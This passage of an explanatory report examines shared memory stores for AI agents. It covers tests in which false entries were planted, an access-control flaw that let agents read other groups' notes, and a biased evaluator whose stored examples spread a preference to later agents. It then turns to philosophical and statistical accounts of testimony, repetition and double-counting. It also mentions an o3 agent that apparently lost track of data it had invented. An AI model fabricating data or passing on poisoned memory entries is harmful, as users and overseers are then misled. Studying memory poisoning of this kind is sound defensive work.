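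To test this, GitHub planted false entries whose citations pointed to irrelevant or missing code. Agents noticed the contradictions in every test case and corrected the entries. This is good evidence that agents check citations, but these entries were fairly easy to catch, and a false entry whose citation seems to support it would be harder to detect. The approach also suits code better than other subjects, because a citation to code points to what the claim describes, whereas a forum post only shows what someone asserted.

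Shared memory seems to help agents with their work. In GitHub's comparison, developers accepted 90 percent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83 percent when it did not. Developers who want this benefit will probably keep giving agents write access, so the quality of the records matters.

### Tests of a live service

Three of the five researchers who wrote *Governed Shared Memory* work at Caura.ai, the company behind MemClaw, a memory service for groups of agents. The other two are at Ben-Gurion University. They describe four ways in which shared memory can fail:

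- Unauthorized leakage: an agent retrieves something it should not see, such as billing notes meant for the finance team.
- Stale propagation: one agent updates a customer's address, but another continues to use the old one.
- Contradiction persistence: two incompatible claims stay in the store, and readers have no principled way to choose between them.
- Provenance collapse: nobody can trace an entry to its author, source or date.

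The researchers then tested MemClaw for each of these. To test provenance, they stored 50 chains of four entries each, in which every entry after the first named the one it was based on. They could trace all 50 chains back to the start, and MemClaw had recorded the right author at every step. This shows that MemClaw preserves links between entries once they are recorded, but it has no link to preserve if B doesn't say that its plan relied on A's note. The test program supplied the links, so the test didn't measure how often working agents would record them.

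In the test of contradictions, the researchers submitted 200 pairs of conflicting statements, and MemClaw rejected 206 of the 400 statements as duplicates. It stored both statements in only 90 of the pairs. In all 90, it detected the conflict and marked the older statement as outdated.

The duplicate filter runs before the check for contradictions, and two conflicting claims often have almost the same wording. "The service allows 60 requests a minute" differs from the false entry by a single number, so the filter might reject the correction and leave the error in place. The researchers recommend checking for contradictions first. They also say that overly repetitive test statements caused some of the 206 rejections, so that count doesn't measure how often the filter would block genuine corrections.

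Replacing the older statement also helps only when the newer one is right. If the store had contained the correct limit and A had then added the number from the forum, the same rule could have marked the correct entry as outdated, because it compares the claims by date and not by evidence.

The researchers also found a fault in MemClaw's access controls. An agent restricted to its own group's notes could open another group's note if it had the note's identifier. The company fixed this the next day, and 36 further attempts all failed. The results for searches are harder to interpret. In one test, 72 of 164 searches returned notes that the searching agent should not have seen, but in another, agents from outside the group found nothing in 80 searches. If agents can see other groups' notes, a mistake in one group can spread to others.

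Margalit and colleagues acknowledge evaluating their own product. They report several unflattering results and have published their test program and records, which makes the study more credible than a typical company evaluation. But they used a single customer account and didn't compare MemClaw with any other service.

### Habits that spread through stored examples

Agents also store their past work as examples for later tasks, and these examples can pass on a habit even if they contain no false statements. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, studied whether a biased evaluator could affect future agents this way. An agent wrote four answers to each of 20 open-ended questions, and an evaluator that preferred longer answers chose one of the four for the store. Another agent then answered new questions using these examples. Liu compared its answers with those it gave when a neutral evaluator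 had chosen the examples.

The comparison uses a distance between two sets of scores, which is roughly the average amount the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. For example, if one set is 0.2 and 0.4 and the other is 0.3 and 0.5, the distance is 0.1. A distance of zero means the biased examples had no measurable effect.

On DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance averaged 13.18 over three runs. It fell to 2.03 when a language model summarised the examples before storing them, presumably because the summaries were shorter. Summarising therefore reduced this bias, although it made Kwon's hearsay more misleading. The distance was zero on the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Liu ran only once.

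The figure of 13.18 is hard to interpret. Liu describes the evaluators' scores as running from 0 to 1, so two sets of scores can't differ by more than 1, and the figure must be on some other scale. The biased stored examples were only slightly longer than the neutral ones, averaging 298 words compared with 290. The result is decent evidence that one older model picked up the preference, but 13.18 shouldn't be taken as a measure of how strongly it did.

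Liu also tried an evaluator that preferred answers with phrases such as "studies show". An early exploratory run produced a distance of 11.45, but all 15 later controlled runs produced zero. The zeros don't rule out that such a habit can spread. In at least some of the controlled runs, candidate answers got similar scores however many of these phrases they contained, so the evaluator may have had little influence on what was stored.

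Liu reports "no observed safe threshold" for the share of biased examples, but the experiment used only the older DeepSeek model and tested no share smaller than 20 percent. At 20 percent, about one in five of the examples the agent retrieved was biased, and the distance was 1.2, compared with 9.7 when every example was biased. The experiment doesn't show what would happen at 1 percent, or with a single bad entry like A's. Liu also gives a curve for the preference for authoritative phrases, but it comes from the exploratory run that later runs failed to reproduce. On DeepSeek V4-Pro, even a store made up entirely of examples chosen for their length had no measurable effect.

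## Whether a shared record counts as a memory

Developers call an agent's stored notes its memory. In the example of the request limit, agent A stored a guess from a forum post, a summary removed the doubt, and agent C later found the number in the shared store. It seems natural to say that C then had a false memory of the limit. The argument for saying so has three steps:

1. The store does for the agents what memory does for a person.
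2. Whatever plays that role is memory.
3. So a false entry is a false memory of the group, or of each agent that reads it.

If the argument fails, C did not misremember anything. It believed what another agent had written, which philosophers would call accepting testimony.

The first premise is only partly true. A store carries information from one occasion to a later one, as memory does. But a person who remembers a dinner with a friend can usually search their memory for more details, such as what they ate or who paid, whereas C has only a line of text. People also remember events as part of their own lives. Shoemaker (1970) pointed out that if you have a full and accurate memory of shouting on some occasion, you can't be wrong that the person who shouted was you. But an agent that reads the unsigned note "I tested this yesterday" could easily think it ran the test when another agent did.

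People can also remember something only as a fact. *Extended and Constructive Remembering* (Sutton and Windhorst, 2009) gives the example of someone who remembers that a bee stung them at 18 months but doesn't remember being stung. An entry about a request limit is also just a fact, so C shouldn't have to relive anything for it to count as a memory. But a person who remembers a fact must have learned it earlier, and C is seeing the number for the first time.

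### What remembering an event requires

The best-known account of remembering comes from a 1966 paper by the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, write that it came to dominate the philosophy of memory. As Sutton and Windhorst report it, a person remembers something only if:

- they represent it now, within certain limits of accuracy;
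- they observed it or, if it was something private such as an itch, it was theirs;
- their experience of it left a state in them, a memory trace, that helps to produce what they now represent.

This is the causal theory of memory. C fails the second condition because it never saw the forum post. The third is harder to apply, and Martin and Deutscher spent much of their paper on it. In one of their cases, Kent is in an accident and tells Gray about it. A later accident erases Kent's memory of the first, and Gray then tells him the whole story. Kent can now describe the first accident, and his description comes from his own experience, by way of Gray. But he can repeat only what Gray told him, so Martin and Deutscher deny that he remembers it.

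Martin and Deutscher rejected the idea that Kent fails to remember because the information left his body. They imagined a student who burns chemical formulae into one palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch in the examination. The information never leaves the student's body, yet the student remembers only what is on the palm, not what was in the book. They also imagined creatures that carry factory-made metal boxes and can remember nothing without them. While connected to the boxes, the creatures remember as people do, without having to ask the boxes questions, and Martin and Deutscher were happy to call this remembering.

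So the causal theory doesn't rule out keeping memories in a file. But it does give a reason to doubt the second premise, because a record can supply the right information at the right time and still have the wrong causal history.

The theory also has an awkward consequence for people. A witness who saw a stop sign and later "remembers" a yield sign from a questionnaire has only an apparent memory, since there was no yield sign to leave a trace. Saying that C fails to remember the limit therefore doesn't distinguish C from the misled witness, who fails in the same sense. The difference is that the witness seems to recall seeing the yield sign, while C need not seem to recall anything.

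Sutton and Windhorst raise a further difficulty, using the example of a car crash seen in poor light. A witness remembers a green car as blue, hears from someone else that it was green, and comes to remember it as green. The blue memory has the right causal history but is inaccurate. The green memory is accurate, but the theory does not count it as remembering because the colour came from someone else. They suggest that the theory may have to give up either the accuracy condition or the unbroken chain of traces. In their view, most remembering, including accurate remembering, resembles a collage.

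According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, the prevailing view is now that memory normally constructs new content. Critics of the causal theory of memory object that several experiences can shape a single trace, which makes it hard to say which event the trace represents. Langland-Hassan's *Propping up the Causal Theory* defends the theory against this objection. A summary of ten sessions by one agent has the same problem, since a sentence in it may not come from any single session.

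Kourken Michaelian goes further and argues that remembering doesn't require a trace. On this view, a person remembers when a reliable system for imagining their own past produces a representation of an event, wherever the materials came from. The witness with the green car can then count as remembering. This removes one obstacle for C but leaves two others. A's reading of the forum is not part of C's past, and a search that returns whatever best matches the query isn't a reliable guide to what happened.

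### Notebooks and partners

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best support for the second premise. In its main example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was there before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have had a false belief, which is the third step of the argument for a notebook with one user.

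Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically accepts what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past.

Some agents come close to meeting the first three. Anthropic's memory tool has them check their notes first, and the agents that Li and colleagues tested rarely questioned an uncontested entry. But GitHub's software prompts agents to check the code an entry cites, and agents that do so are not accepting the entry automatically. By this standard, a store becomes less of a memory as its designers make it safer, so calling it a memory should not count as praise.

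C also lacks the fourth feature, since it never accepted the claim before. Clark and Chalmers say it is arguable whether belief requires this feature, because perhaps people can acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They leave open whether Otto would believe a new entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but in a shared store, most entries come from someone else.

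Without the fourth condition, C would believe the false limit before searching for it, just as Otto believes the address before he looks it up. Every other agent that relied on the store in the same way would also believe the limit as soon as it was entered. Exposure would no longer have to come before adoption, so an experimenter could not ask how many of the agents that read a claim went on to believe it. It therefore makes sense to keep the condition, at least for shared stores.

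Perhaps the group itself remembers. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called it transactive memory when members of a group hold different information and know who holds what. The basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered names, and Clark and Chalmers cite a newspaper report that his wife, Nell, recognised people for him at 36 consecutive championship finals. They think one partner in such a couple could serve the other as Otto's notebook serves Otto, given enough trust, reliance and access.

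Sutton and colleagues have studied how older couples talk about their past. Sutton and Windhorst quote a couple trying to recall a show they saw on their honeymoon some 50 years earlier. One remembers that John Hanson was in it, which prompts the other to recall the title, *Desert Song*. Neither could have produced both pieces alone. Sutton and Windhorst think that this can meet even Martin and Deutscher's criteria for remembering, because each partner still has fragments of the experience and the fragments combine. They do not say the same of Kent, who has no fragments left to combine with Gray's story.

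Agents could do something similar if one had seen the service reject requests, another had seen when the failures happened, and they worked out the limit together. C isn't doing this when it reads a finished sentence. A transactive memory also requires members to know roughly who knows what, and they can't learn that from an unsigned entry.

If the group were a single rememberer, it could have a false memory to correct, but there would be no social contagion within it. The two versions of the argument's conclusion therefore describe different things, and only the version about separate readers resembles two witnesses talking about a crash.

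### Whether the reasons travel with the claim

Philosophers also ask what gives someone the right to believe something they remember or are told. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that memory and testimony can work in the same way. Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, explains that Burge calls a process purely preservative if it keeps a claim available without adding to its content or support. In a long proof, for example, memory carries the earlier lines forward. You use line three without first arguing that you seem to remember it and that your memory is good. Burge thought that when a colleague tells you something, the claim can likewise reach you with whatever support the colleague had.

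Malmgren rejects this for testimony but not for memory. *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (Christensen and Kornblith, 1997) shows why with an example. Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner. If Ben learns that he only hallucinated Mary's remark, he loses his reason to believe in the sign. But someone who has followed a proof with the help of a diagram still has their reason to believe the conclusion after learning that the diagram was a hallucination. So the fact that Mary said it is part of Ben's reason. The question is still open, and *Preserving Reasons* (Longworth, 2021) defends a view on which a listener can come to believe something for the speaker's own reasons.

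Christensen and Kornblith also doubt that human memory merely preserves information. They reject the picture of memory as a hall of records because people's other beliefs affect what they take in, keep and recall. A plain text file fits that picture much better than a brain does, but software that rewrites its entries does not. By Burge's definition, the two products that turned Kwon's hearsay into confident statements failed to preserve it, because they gave the claims a force they originally lacked.

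Lackey (2005), in *Memory as a generative epistemic source*, argued against the common assumption that memory can only preserve knowledge. One of her examples, retold by Senor (2007) in *Preserving Preservationism*, is about Nora, whose friends have persuaded her that atheists are unreliable. Calvin, an atheist who is very reliable, tells her something about history. Caught off guard, she believes it. Her view of atheists gives her a reason to doubt Calvin, so she doesn't yet know that it's true. Years later she has forgotten her view of atheists but still believes Calvin's claim. Lackey thinks Nora now knows the claim is true, although she has learned nothing new.

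Senor replies that a forgotten doubt can still count against a belief, just as forgotten evidence can still count for one. For example, most people know that Lincoln was killed in Ford's Theatre but don't remember who taught them.

Whichever of them is right about Nora, C gained no knowledge. Nora's doubt was groundless and her source was good, whereas A had good reason to doubt the forum post, which was wrong. Removing the word "probably" therefore only took away a warning.

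Senor accepts a less disputed way that memory can generate knowledge. People see more than they form beliefs about, so they may later recall a scene and notice something in it for the first time. An agent can do the same with a saved transcript or screenshot, but not with a one-line summary, which leaves out the details that nobody noticed.

For AI agents, the most useful account is Barnett's *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* In Barnett's example, a detective concludes from some clues that Professor Plum is the murderer and tells the chief of police. The detective's belief rests on the clues, even when the detective isn't thinking about them, while the chief has only the detective's word. Years later, the detective has forgotten the case and finds the conclusion in an old diary. Barnett argues that the detective is now in the chief's position and has to decide whether to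 trust the diary.

The problem remains even though the diary is the detective's own. Suppose the detective reads two conclusions in it without the reasons for them, and one was reached for good reasons and the other for bad ones. Believing one and not the other would be irrational without some reason to prefer it.

The same change can happen to an agent within an afternoon. The agent is like the detective while the evidence is in its context window, and like the chief once the window has been cleared and only the conclusion is left in a file. On this account, the important boundary is the edge of the context window, not the division between one agent and another.

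### Three notes

These accounts give different answers for three notes that an agent might find:

| Note | Causal theory | Conditions of Clark and Chalmers | Account of Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own old note | Probably not remembering | Can meet all four | Testimony, unless the file is part of the agent's mind |
| Another agent's note, labelled as such | Testimony | Fails on past acceptance | Testimony |
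| A note with no label | Depends on who wrote it | Depends on who wrote it | Testimony from an unknown source |

The agent's own note has the best claim to be a memory. Agents resemble the creatures with the metal boxes because without their files they keep nothing from earlier sessions. But the boxes hold traces of everything the creatures can recall about an event, whereas a note may hold one sentence. An agent that reads "limit is 100" can report only what the sentence contains, like Kent after listening to Gray. If the software reloads the full transcript, the agent can recover details that no summary mentioned, and the case for calling this remembering is much stronger.

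The agent that reads a record may not be the agent that wrote it. A developer can replace the model and keep the files, so the new model reads notes that the old one wrote in the first person. *Précis of memory* (Bernecker, 2010) defends a causal theory on which memory depends only contingently on personal identity, so the new model might still remember what the old one recorded. But then an agent that receives another agent's whole transcript might also remember that agent's work.

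Barnett doubts that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but holds that if it is, his reasons can also be in the notebook. If Otto has also written down who told him the address, that person's word can be his reason for believing it, even when he doesn't look up the name. By the same reasoning, a conclusion in an agent's file could rest on evidence only if the file also contained that evidence. A conclusion recorded without evidence deserves no extra trust just because the agent wrote it. The agents in the AI Village might have spent less time searching for their imaginary contact list if they had treated their own notes as reports that could be wrong.

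The labelled note is the easiest to classify. It can be testimony for C, because C knows that A wrote it and can ask whether A was in a position to know. It can also be part of a group's memory, because the label records who found out what, which helps make the store a transactive memory.

The unlabelled note is the case most like source confusion in people. Suppose it reads "Ran the import at 100 a minute without errors". C may wrongly attribute the import to itself, like a witness who takes a remark for something they saw. But C may also use the number without attributing it to any source, which would be careless but would not be source confusion. An experimenter could tell these apart by asking C where the number came from. None of the experiments on agents described so far did this.

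### A fault in remembering or in trusting

Whether the request limit counts as a false memory matters less than which steps went wrong and how. The summary failed to preserve A's note, which counts as a memory error if anything in a store does. B then trusted an unsupported number and put it into a plan without checking it. Storing A's exact words would have prevented the first error, but B might still have relied on A's guess.

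The available evidence suggests that agents accept false claims mostly out of trust. In Kwon's tests, naming a user as the source of a false claim made almost no difference to four of the five models. Those four accepted the claim even when told its source, so confusion about its origin can't explain their mistake. The o3 agent in the AI Village may be an exception, because it seemed to lose track of which data it had invented.

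Findings about source confusion in people should transfer poorly to agents that share a memory store, because a line of text has none of the vividness or detail that people use to judge where a memory came from. An early memory test helped Huff and colleagues' participants identify where an item had come from, but they had seen the pictures themselves. An agent that knows of an event only from the shared store has no observation of its own to record first.

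Findings about trust are more likely to apply to agents. People took into account how well placed the other person was to know what happened when experimenters gave them that information. Researchers could test whether agents also give less weight to a poorly placed source when a note describes it, for example as "one forum post from three years ago".

Researchers can separate trust from source confusion in people by telling them to leave out anything they only heard from someone else. This instruction needs a change before it works on agents, because an agent can't follow it if the notes aren't labeled with their authors, whether or not the agent is confused. An experimenter would have to give the same agent the same false note with and without its author's name, and tell it both times to report only what it had observed itself. If the agent repeats the claim only when the name is missing,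 it has probably mistaken the note for its own. If it leaves the claim out of its report but still acts on it when it resumes work, it can identify the claim's source but trusts the claim too much.

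## When repetition is mistaken for independent evidence

Agent C has looked up an outside service's request limit in the shared store and found several entries that give it as 100 a minute. If they all come from one forum post, together they are no stronger evidence than the post alone. More entries would help C only if they provided independent support, meaning evidence that doesn't come from the same source as the other evidence for the claim.

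### What a second report adds

Suppose that before reading anything, C thinks there is a one in five chance that the limit is 100, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report like the forum post is three times as likely to appear if the limit is 100 as if it is something else. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, C should multiply the odds by three for each independent report.

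| What C has read | Odds that the limit is 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Three independent reports | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| Three copies of one report | 3 to 4 | 43% |

If C mistakes the copies for independent reports, it goes from thinking the claim is probably false to being fairly sure it's true, even though it has learned nothing new.

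Repetition often falls somewhere between these cases. Suppose agent B checks claims briefly before repeating them, and repeats 90 percent of the true claims it reads and 60 percent of the false ones. B's repetition is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so the second entry raises the odds only from 3:4 to 4.5:4, a probability of about 53 percent.

B's entry can be strong evidence even though B got the claim from A. Its strength depends on how much less likely B would have been to write it if the claim were false. If B repeats 80 percent of what it reads whether or not it is true, its entry adds nothing. But if B had tested the limit, it might repeat 90 percent of true claims and only 10 percent of false ones. Its entry would then multiply the odds by nine and raise C's confidence in the claim to 87 percent, as much as two more independent reports would.

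C rarely knows these rates, but an entry can give some indication of them. "Sent 100 requests a minute for ten minutes, none rejected" describes a check that a false claim would probably have failed, whereas "limit confirmed" doesn't describe any check.

### Do followers add evidence?

Philosophers have argued about the same question for human experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice who hears experts disagree should side with the larger group. One example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Another is a rumour heard from four people who all accepted it uncritically. The additional believers don't seem to make the claim more credible in either case.

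Goldman's argument uses the same arithmetic. If experts X and Y both believe a claim, the novice should multiply the odds by

```
P(X believes it | true)       P(Y believes it | X does, and it is true)
------------------------  ×  -------------------------------------------
P(X believes it | false)      P(Y believes it | X does, and it is false)
```

For the request limit, the first fraction was 3 and the second was 1.5. A blind follower always agrees with X, so the second fraction is 1 ÷ 1, or 1. It is also 1 if Y agrees with X 40 percent of the time when X is right and 40 percent of the time when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

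If X and Y hold the same belief, Y's agreement can add evidence in two ways. Y may have come to the belief without X, like a second eyewitness. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, looked for objections that X had missed, and found that they failed. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of each other. For instance, he would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, assuming that creationists depend more on a few opinion leaders.

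The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they have some reason not to. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often influence each other or are influenced by the same third person. His reply is even stronger for agents that share a memory store, because the store exists so that they can read each other's conclusions.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects the principle that non-independent believers add no evidence. Coady argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, finds the examples of the guru and the rumour unconvincing, and gives a qualified defence of giving weight to the number of people who hold a view. It is hard to dispute that a second believer adds nothing if they are exactly as likely to share the first person's belief when it is false as when it is true, but one can doubt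 how often this is the case. People who pass on a rumour have usually at least found it believable, and may have rejected others.

Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013. *Belief Dependence*, by Zach Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote about the detective's diary), illustrates it with an example and then answers it. Suppose you cheat on a logic exam by looking at the answers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. You would go with Beth and Chad, unless you had seen Chad copy from Beth.

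Lackey says this depends on how Chad copied. If he checked Beth's working, his agreement adds support for her answer, because nobody checked Anna's. The same is true if he only satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, since you now have more reason to trust Beth than Anna. If he copied blindly, his answer adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to Chad's irrational way of forming beliefs. On this view, we don't need a general rule that dependent opinions add nothing.

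Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements, and millions of other people go by its strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the others all say it is male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, you have two conflicting results from equally reliable methods, so you should think the chicken equally likely to be male or female.

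In Barnett's view, an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you had already heard. If everyone judges the chicken by its strut, you know what the rest will say once you have heard one person. Likewise, if Chad blindly copied Beth's answer, you could have predicted his, but if he checked her working, he might have disagreed.

Lackey and Goldman disagree less about the shared store than this might suggest, because both would give B's entry some weight if B had checked the claim and none if B had only repeated it. Barnett's chicken example is more worrying for agents. If a hundred copies of one language model read the same ambiguous web page, they may all misread it in the same way. None of them has copied another, so a record of which agent copied which would show a hundred separate readings.

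### One voice, repeated

People don't seem to make these distinctions when they remember an event. Huff and colleagues' experiment with recall sheets could not show whether false recall rose because participants read an item several times or because several people had listed it.

Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012) separated the effects of repetition and number of sources in *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence*. Participants watched a video of an electrician stealing from a client's house, then read three witness reports. The misleading claims appeared in one report or in all three, and the reports came either from three witnesses or from one witness interviewed three times. Repeated claims misled people more, but the number of witnesses made no difference. In a second experiment, people who had not seen the video read the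 reports and rated their confidence in each claim. Their confidence rose with repetition but not with the number of witnesses.

The reports identified the witnesses only by a number on the cover, which participants could easily have overlooked. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues therefore ran the experiment twice with a different crime, once with written interviews and once with videos in which different actresses played the witnesses (*Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility*, 2023). In each test question, participants chose between the correct detail and the false one.

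| Correct answers about details that the interviews misstated | Written interviews | Video interviews |
|---|---|---|
| False detail given once | 56% | 61% |
| False detail given three times | 46% | 54% |
| One witness | 49% | 58% |
| Three witnesses | 52% | 57% |

O'Donnell and colleagues also made a second comparison in each experiment, with the single mentions spread over all three interviews. In this comparison, repetition had no reliable effect with the videos, which they attributed to chance. Across 19 results from 12 studies, they found that repetition had a moderate average effect of 0.38 standard deviations. The number of witnesses had an average effect of −0.01 across their own experiments and the one by Foster and colleagues.

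These participants made two mistakes. They believed a claim more when one witness repeated it, and they believed it no more when three witnesses made it than when one repeated it. Foster and colleagues think people take a claim's familiarity as a sign that it is accurate. Familiarity depends on how often people have met the claim and carries little information about who made it.

People also misjudge agreement when they are asked directly how many others share a view. O'Donnell and colleagues describe experiments by Weaver and others in which participants read opinions from a focus group and estimated what the whole group thought. When one member gave the same opinion three times, participants thought it had more support, even though each statement had the member's name on it.

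It is unclear whether repetition influences agents in the same way. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, each additional misleading peer also added another repetition. An experimenter could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of additional peers by giving an agent the same false entry several times, signed either by one agent or by several.

### When a claim comes back to its source

In a group, a claim can also return to the person who first made it. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model in which each member of a group repeatedly replaces their estimate with an average of their own and their neighbours' estimates. Suppose A thinks a limit is 100, while B and C think it is 60. A talks to both B and C, but they never talk to each other.

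| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| After one round | 73.3 | 80 | 80 |
| After two rounds | 77.8 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| In the end | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 |

After one round, A has the average of all three original estimates and should stop there. But B and C now say 80, so A moves back up towards its own first guess. It treats their 80 as new information, though A's original 100 makes up half the weight in that average.

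DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". Because of this bias, a person's influence depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. In the example, A's first guess has a weight of three sevenths in the final figure instead of one third, only because A has two neighbours and the others have one.

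A shared store differs from DeGroot's model because it keeps old statements. In DeGroot's group, each person has only one current estimate, and the estimates settle down. When agent B restates agent A's claim, the store keeps both entries, so an agent that counts entries becomes more confident each time the claim is repeated. An entry's influence also depends less on who talks to whom than on how often the search returns it.

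Repetition can mislead a group even when its members reason correctly. Suppose people take turns guessing aloud whether the limit is 60 or 100. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and follows it when otherwise undecided. If the first two people both say 100, the third should say 100 too, even if their own clue points to 60, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called this an informational cascade.

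The first two people are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine. Otherwise they disagree, and the next two people start again. One group in five therefore ends up agreeing on the wrong answer, whatever its size. If a hundred people had shared their clues instead of their guesses, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

People in a cascade can work out that the later guesses add no information, so one good new piece of evidence may be enough to change their minds. An agent that treats every entry in a store as independent evidence will be harder to correct as the entries accumulate. But if each agent also records the evidence behind its conclusion, which people in a cascade keep to themselves, a later agent can combine the evidence.

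Engineers encountered double counting in sensor networks. Suppose a radar station locates an aircraft with a typical error of 100 metres. Averaging two independent readings of this quality reduces the typical error to about 71 metres. If the second reading is the first one relayed by another station, the typical error is still 100 metres, but the software will report 71, and after another such exchange it will report 50.

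One remedy is to label each reading so that no station uses it twice. Another is covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. It combines estimates without assuming they are independent. If two stations report the same position with the same error, its combined estimate is no more certain than either one.

Entries in a store have no stated margin of error, and agents change their wording, so neither method can be applied directly. An agent could still follow the cautious principle and gain no confidence from agreement of unknown origin. C would then stay at 43 percent however many unexplained entries it found. C would sometimes be too doubtful, since three such entries might be independent and justify 87 percent.

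### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

It may be possible to infer who copied from whom even if nobody recorded it. The same right answer in two exam papers is little evidence of copying, but the same strange wrong answer suggests it. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turns this idea into a method for websites and databases that disagree.

In their example, five sources list where five researchers work. The first source is right about all of them. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, with some changes, and a majority vote gives the wrong workplace for three of the researchers.

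A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared right answer. Suppose an independent source is wrong about a fact 20 percent of the time, there are 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80 percent of its data. Two independent sources will both be right about 64 percent of facts (0.8 × 0.8) and will share a wrong answer on only 0.04 percent (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 100). If one copies from the other, these figures rise to 76.8 percent and about 16 percent. A shared right answer is therefore only 1.2 times as likely with copying as without it, while a shared wrong answer is about 400 times as likely.

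To use this, the software has to identify which answers are wrong, which requires identifying who copied. Dong and colleagues start with a rough guess about copying, choose the best-supported answers, use those to revise the guess, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

A likely copier still gets part of a vote, because it may have found some facts itself. Suppose that three sources agree, that each pair has a 40 percent chance of one copying from the other, and that a copier has an 80 percent chance of copying any given fact. The first source counts as one vote. The second counts as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the third, which could have copied from either, as 0.68² ≈ 0.46. The total is 2.14 votes, close to the 2.08 that Dong and colleagues get by considering every possible pattern of copying.

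They tested the method on the authors of computer science books as listed by 877 online bookstores. For 100 books, they compared the results with the names on the covers:

| Method | Author lists that were right |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Giving accurate bookstores more weight | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, and treating similar spellings as partial agreement | 89% |

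Software that gives more weight to accurate sources can do worse than a simple majority vote if it ignores copying, as happened in a simulation where most of the sources were copiers. A source that many others copy always seems to agree with the majority, so it looks accurate. But a majority vote among the ten bookstores that others were most likely to copy was right for only 58 percent of the books.

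The method is much less effective against copiers that vary their data. In another simulation, Dong and colleagues added sources that all gave the same false value for one fact. It took about 500 of these sources to make the software accept the false value when they copied 80 percent of their other data from each other, but only six when they copied half.

The method is hard to apply to a shared store mainly because it needs many facts on which to compare two sources, and A and B may have written about only one subject in common. It also assumes a snapshot in which no sources copy in a circle, whereas agents with a shared store keep rereading and rewriting each other's entries. This assumption may not matter much, because the results barely changed when Dong and colleagues let some of their simulated sources copy from each other.

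A store's designers also have information that Dong and colleagues lacked. The software that runs the store handles every search, so it can record that B retrieved the entry from day 7 before writing its plan on day 9. That record would be a good reason not to count the entry and the plan as independent, though it would not prove that B relied on the entry.

### Counting sources instead of entries

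Even agents that never read each other's work may make the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much this weakens a vote. If each of N agents is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between whether one agent is right and whether another is, the variance of the share of right answers is

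p(1 − p) ÷ N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Without correlation, the second factor is 1, and the variance shrinks towards zero as agents are added. When agents are correlated, N of them are only as dependable as N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent agents and a hundred to 1.98, and adding more never brings the total above two. If the agents are perfect copies, ρ is 1 and any number of them is equivalent to one.

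In *Beyond Memory Majority*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to agents' stored entries. They call a wrong answer a "false majority" when it wins because several entries repeat the same evidence. Their system, CAMA, is designed to prevent this by counting sources of evidence instead of entries.

CAMA first retrieves ten entries and sorts them into at most six groups, each representing one underlying piece of evidence. An entry can belong partly to several groups. A trained neural network does the sorting, using any recorded links between entries as hints. Whether two entries overlap depends on the question, so Lin and colleagues do not group entries by recorded source alone. Suppose one entry says how many requests an agent sent in a test, and another says when the service began to reject them. C needs both to work out the limit. But if the question is whether the agent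 tested the right service, both entries depend on the same test and count as one piece of evidence.

The system then estimates the effective number of independent sources. Each group gets a score equal to its strongest membership, so further copies do not raise it. Dividing each score by the total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and with the setting that Lin and colleagues use, the formula is

effective number = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …)

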